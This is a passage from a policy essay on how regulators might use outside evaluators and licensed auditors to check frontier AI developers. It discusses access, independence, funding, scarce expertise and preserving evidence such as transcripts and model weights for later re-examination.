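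The critics are right about the gap between what was promised and what was agreed, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. For a regulator, though, it is more useful to compare that access with a written report. An evaluator with six weeks and a selection of transcripts can find errors that no written description would reveal. The pilots cannot show that OpenAI is safe overall, because no one in them is responsible for examining the whole company.

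Asking the company to confirm employees' remarks can prevent mistakes, because a researcher may misunderstand a casual comment. But employees are most useful when they say something the company would prefer not to confirm, and they may not speak to the researcher if they expect the company to hear about it.

### Auditors who report only conclusions

A licensed auditor could examine everything and tell the state only whether the company had met a standard. This leaves officials with almost nothing sensitive to store. It also brings them back to an attestation, though one from somebody with less reason to be wrong. Compare two invented statements:

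"In our opinion, the company follows its security framework."

"In our opinion, the company follows its security framework, with one exception. We spent 30 days on site, chose the records ourselves and tested 12 of the 40 controls. Eleven worked, and the company has repaired the twelfth. It refused to give us the server-room logs, so we cannot say whether anyone entered the room without permission."

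The longer statement would still be short, and it would tell a thief little, at least once the repair works. It would let an official see how much the auditor examined and ask for the logs.

Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 bring outside auditors into state law. California's two measures initially differed on who should vouch for an auditor. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Legislators had more than a year to amend both measures, so the duties California adopted may differ from those in the drafts.

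If a certificate protects a company in court, the company will look for the most lenient body that can issue one, so the state must watch the certifiers closely. A register of auditors makes it easier to exclude a dishonest one, but enrolment does not show that an auditor understands frontier models or saw the right records.

The federal accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors but does not specify how they should work. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for this work and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That could take years, since the developers still have most of the expertise.

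Long before these laws, METR said its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots or research collaborations, conducted under confidentiality agreements, and should not be considered audits. Lawmakers who require an audit need to define the access and independence it involves, or a developer could meet the requirement with a much weaker review.

### Money, goodwill and scarce experts

An evaluator paid by the company it judges has a reason to be lenient. METR and Transluce avoid this by refusing payment from OpenAI for their assessments, though they accept computing resources. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth in six days. Evaluators that refuse a fee still depend on the developer for access, which is what they need most. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one says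 so.

A regulator could collect fees from all developers, choose each developer's evaluator and pay for the computing, so that evaluators would lose nothing by reporting bad news. The regulator would also need the power to compel access, which section 705 of the Defense Production Act provides for national defence. Officials can order a company to open its files, but they still need its engineers' help to understand an unfamiliar system. OpenAI's researchers gave that help willingly during a busy month.

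The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months at one developer. If ten developers each had one assessment of that size a year, the total would be

10 × 6 × 4 = 240 person-months

or 20 people working full time, all of them able to understand frontier models and acceptable to companies with valuable secrets. If the work involved classified information about weapons or foreign intelligence, they would need security clearances too, and fewer people would qualify. By comparison, a single specialist could probably handle the same developers' checkable test reports. Inspection on this scale makes sense for the few claims on which safety most depends, and is a wasteful way to find out how many times a developer ran a test.

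### What a later regulator can re-examine

Evaluators usually leave the evidence with the developer, which protects the developer but makes the evaluation hard to repeat. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the transcripts between visits or afterwards. They could not check one late addition to their report against the original records, and they had not rerun some early experiments on the fuller data. They also mention a few searches from the first visit that they "no longer recall". Such gaps are understandable after six hurried days, but a new official who reopened the case in 2028 would have the same gaps in the record.

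As with raw records, the developer could preserve the files that make up the missing record while the regulator keeps only their digital fingerprints. The developer would also need to preserve the evaluators' searches and notes.

The model is also part of the record. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was a sensible precaution but prevented the investigators from testing any of their explanations on it. A rule could require the developer to keep the encrypted weights and rerun the model in a secure setting if a regulator asks.
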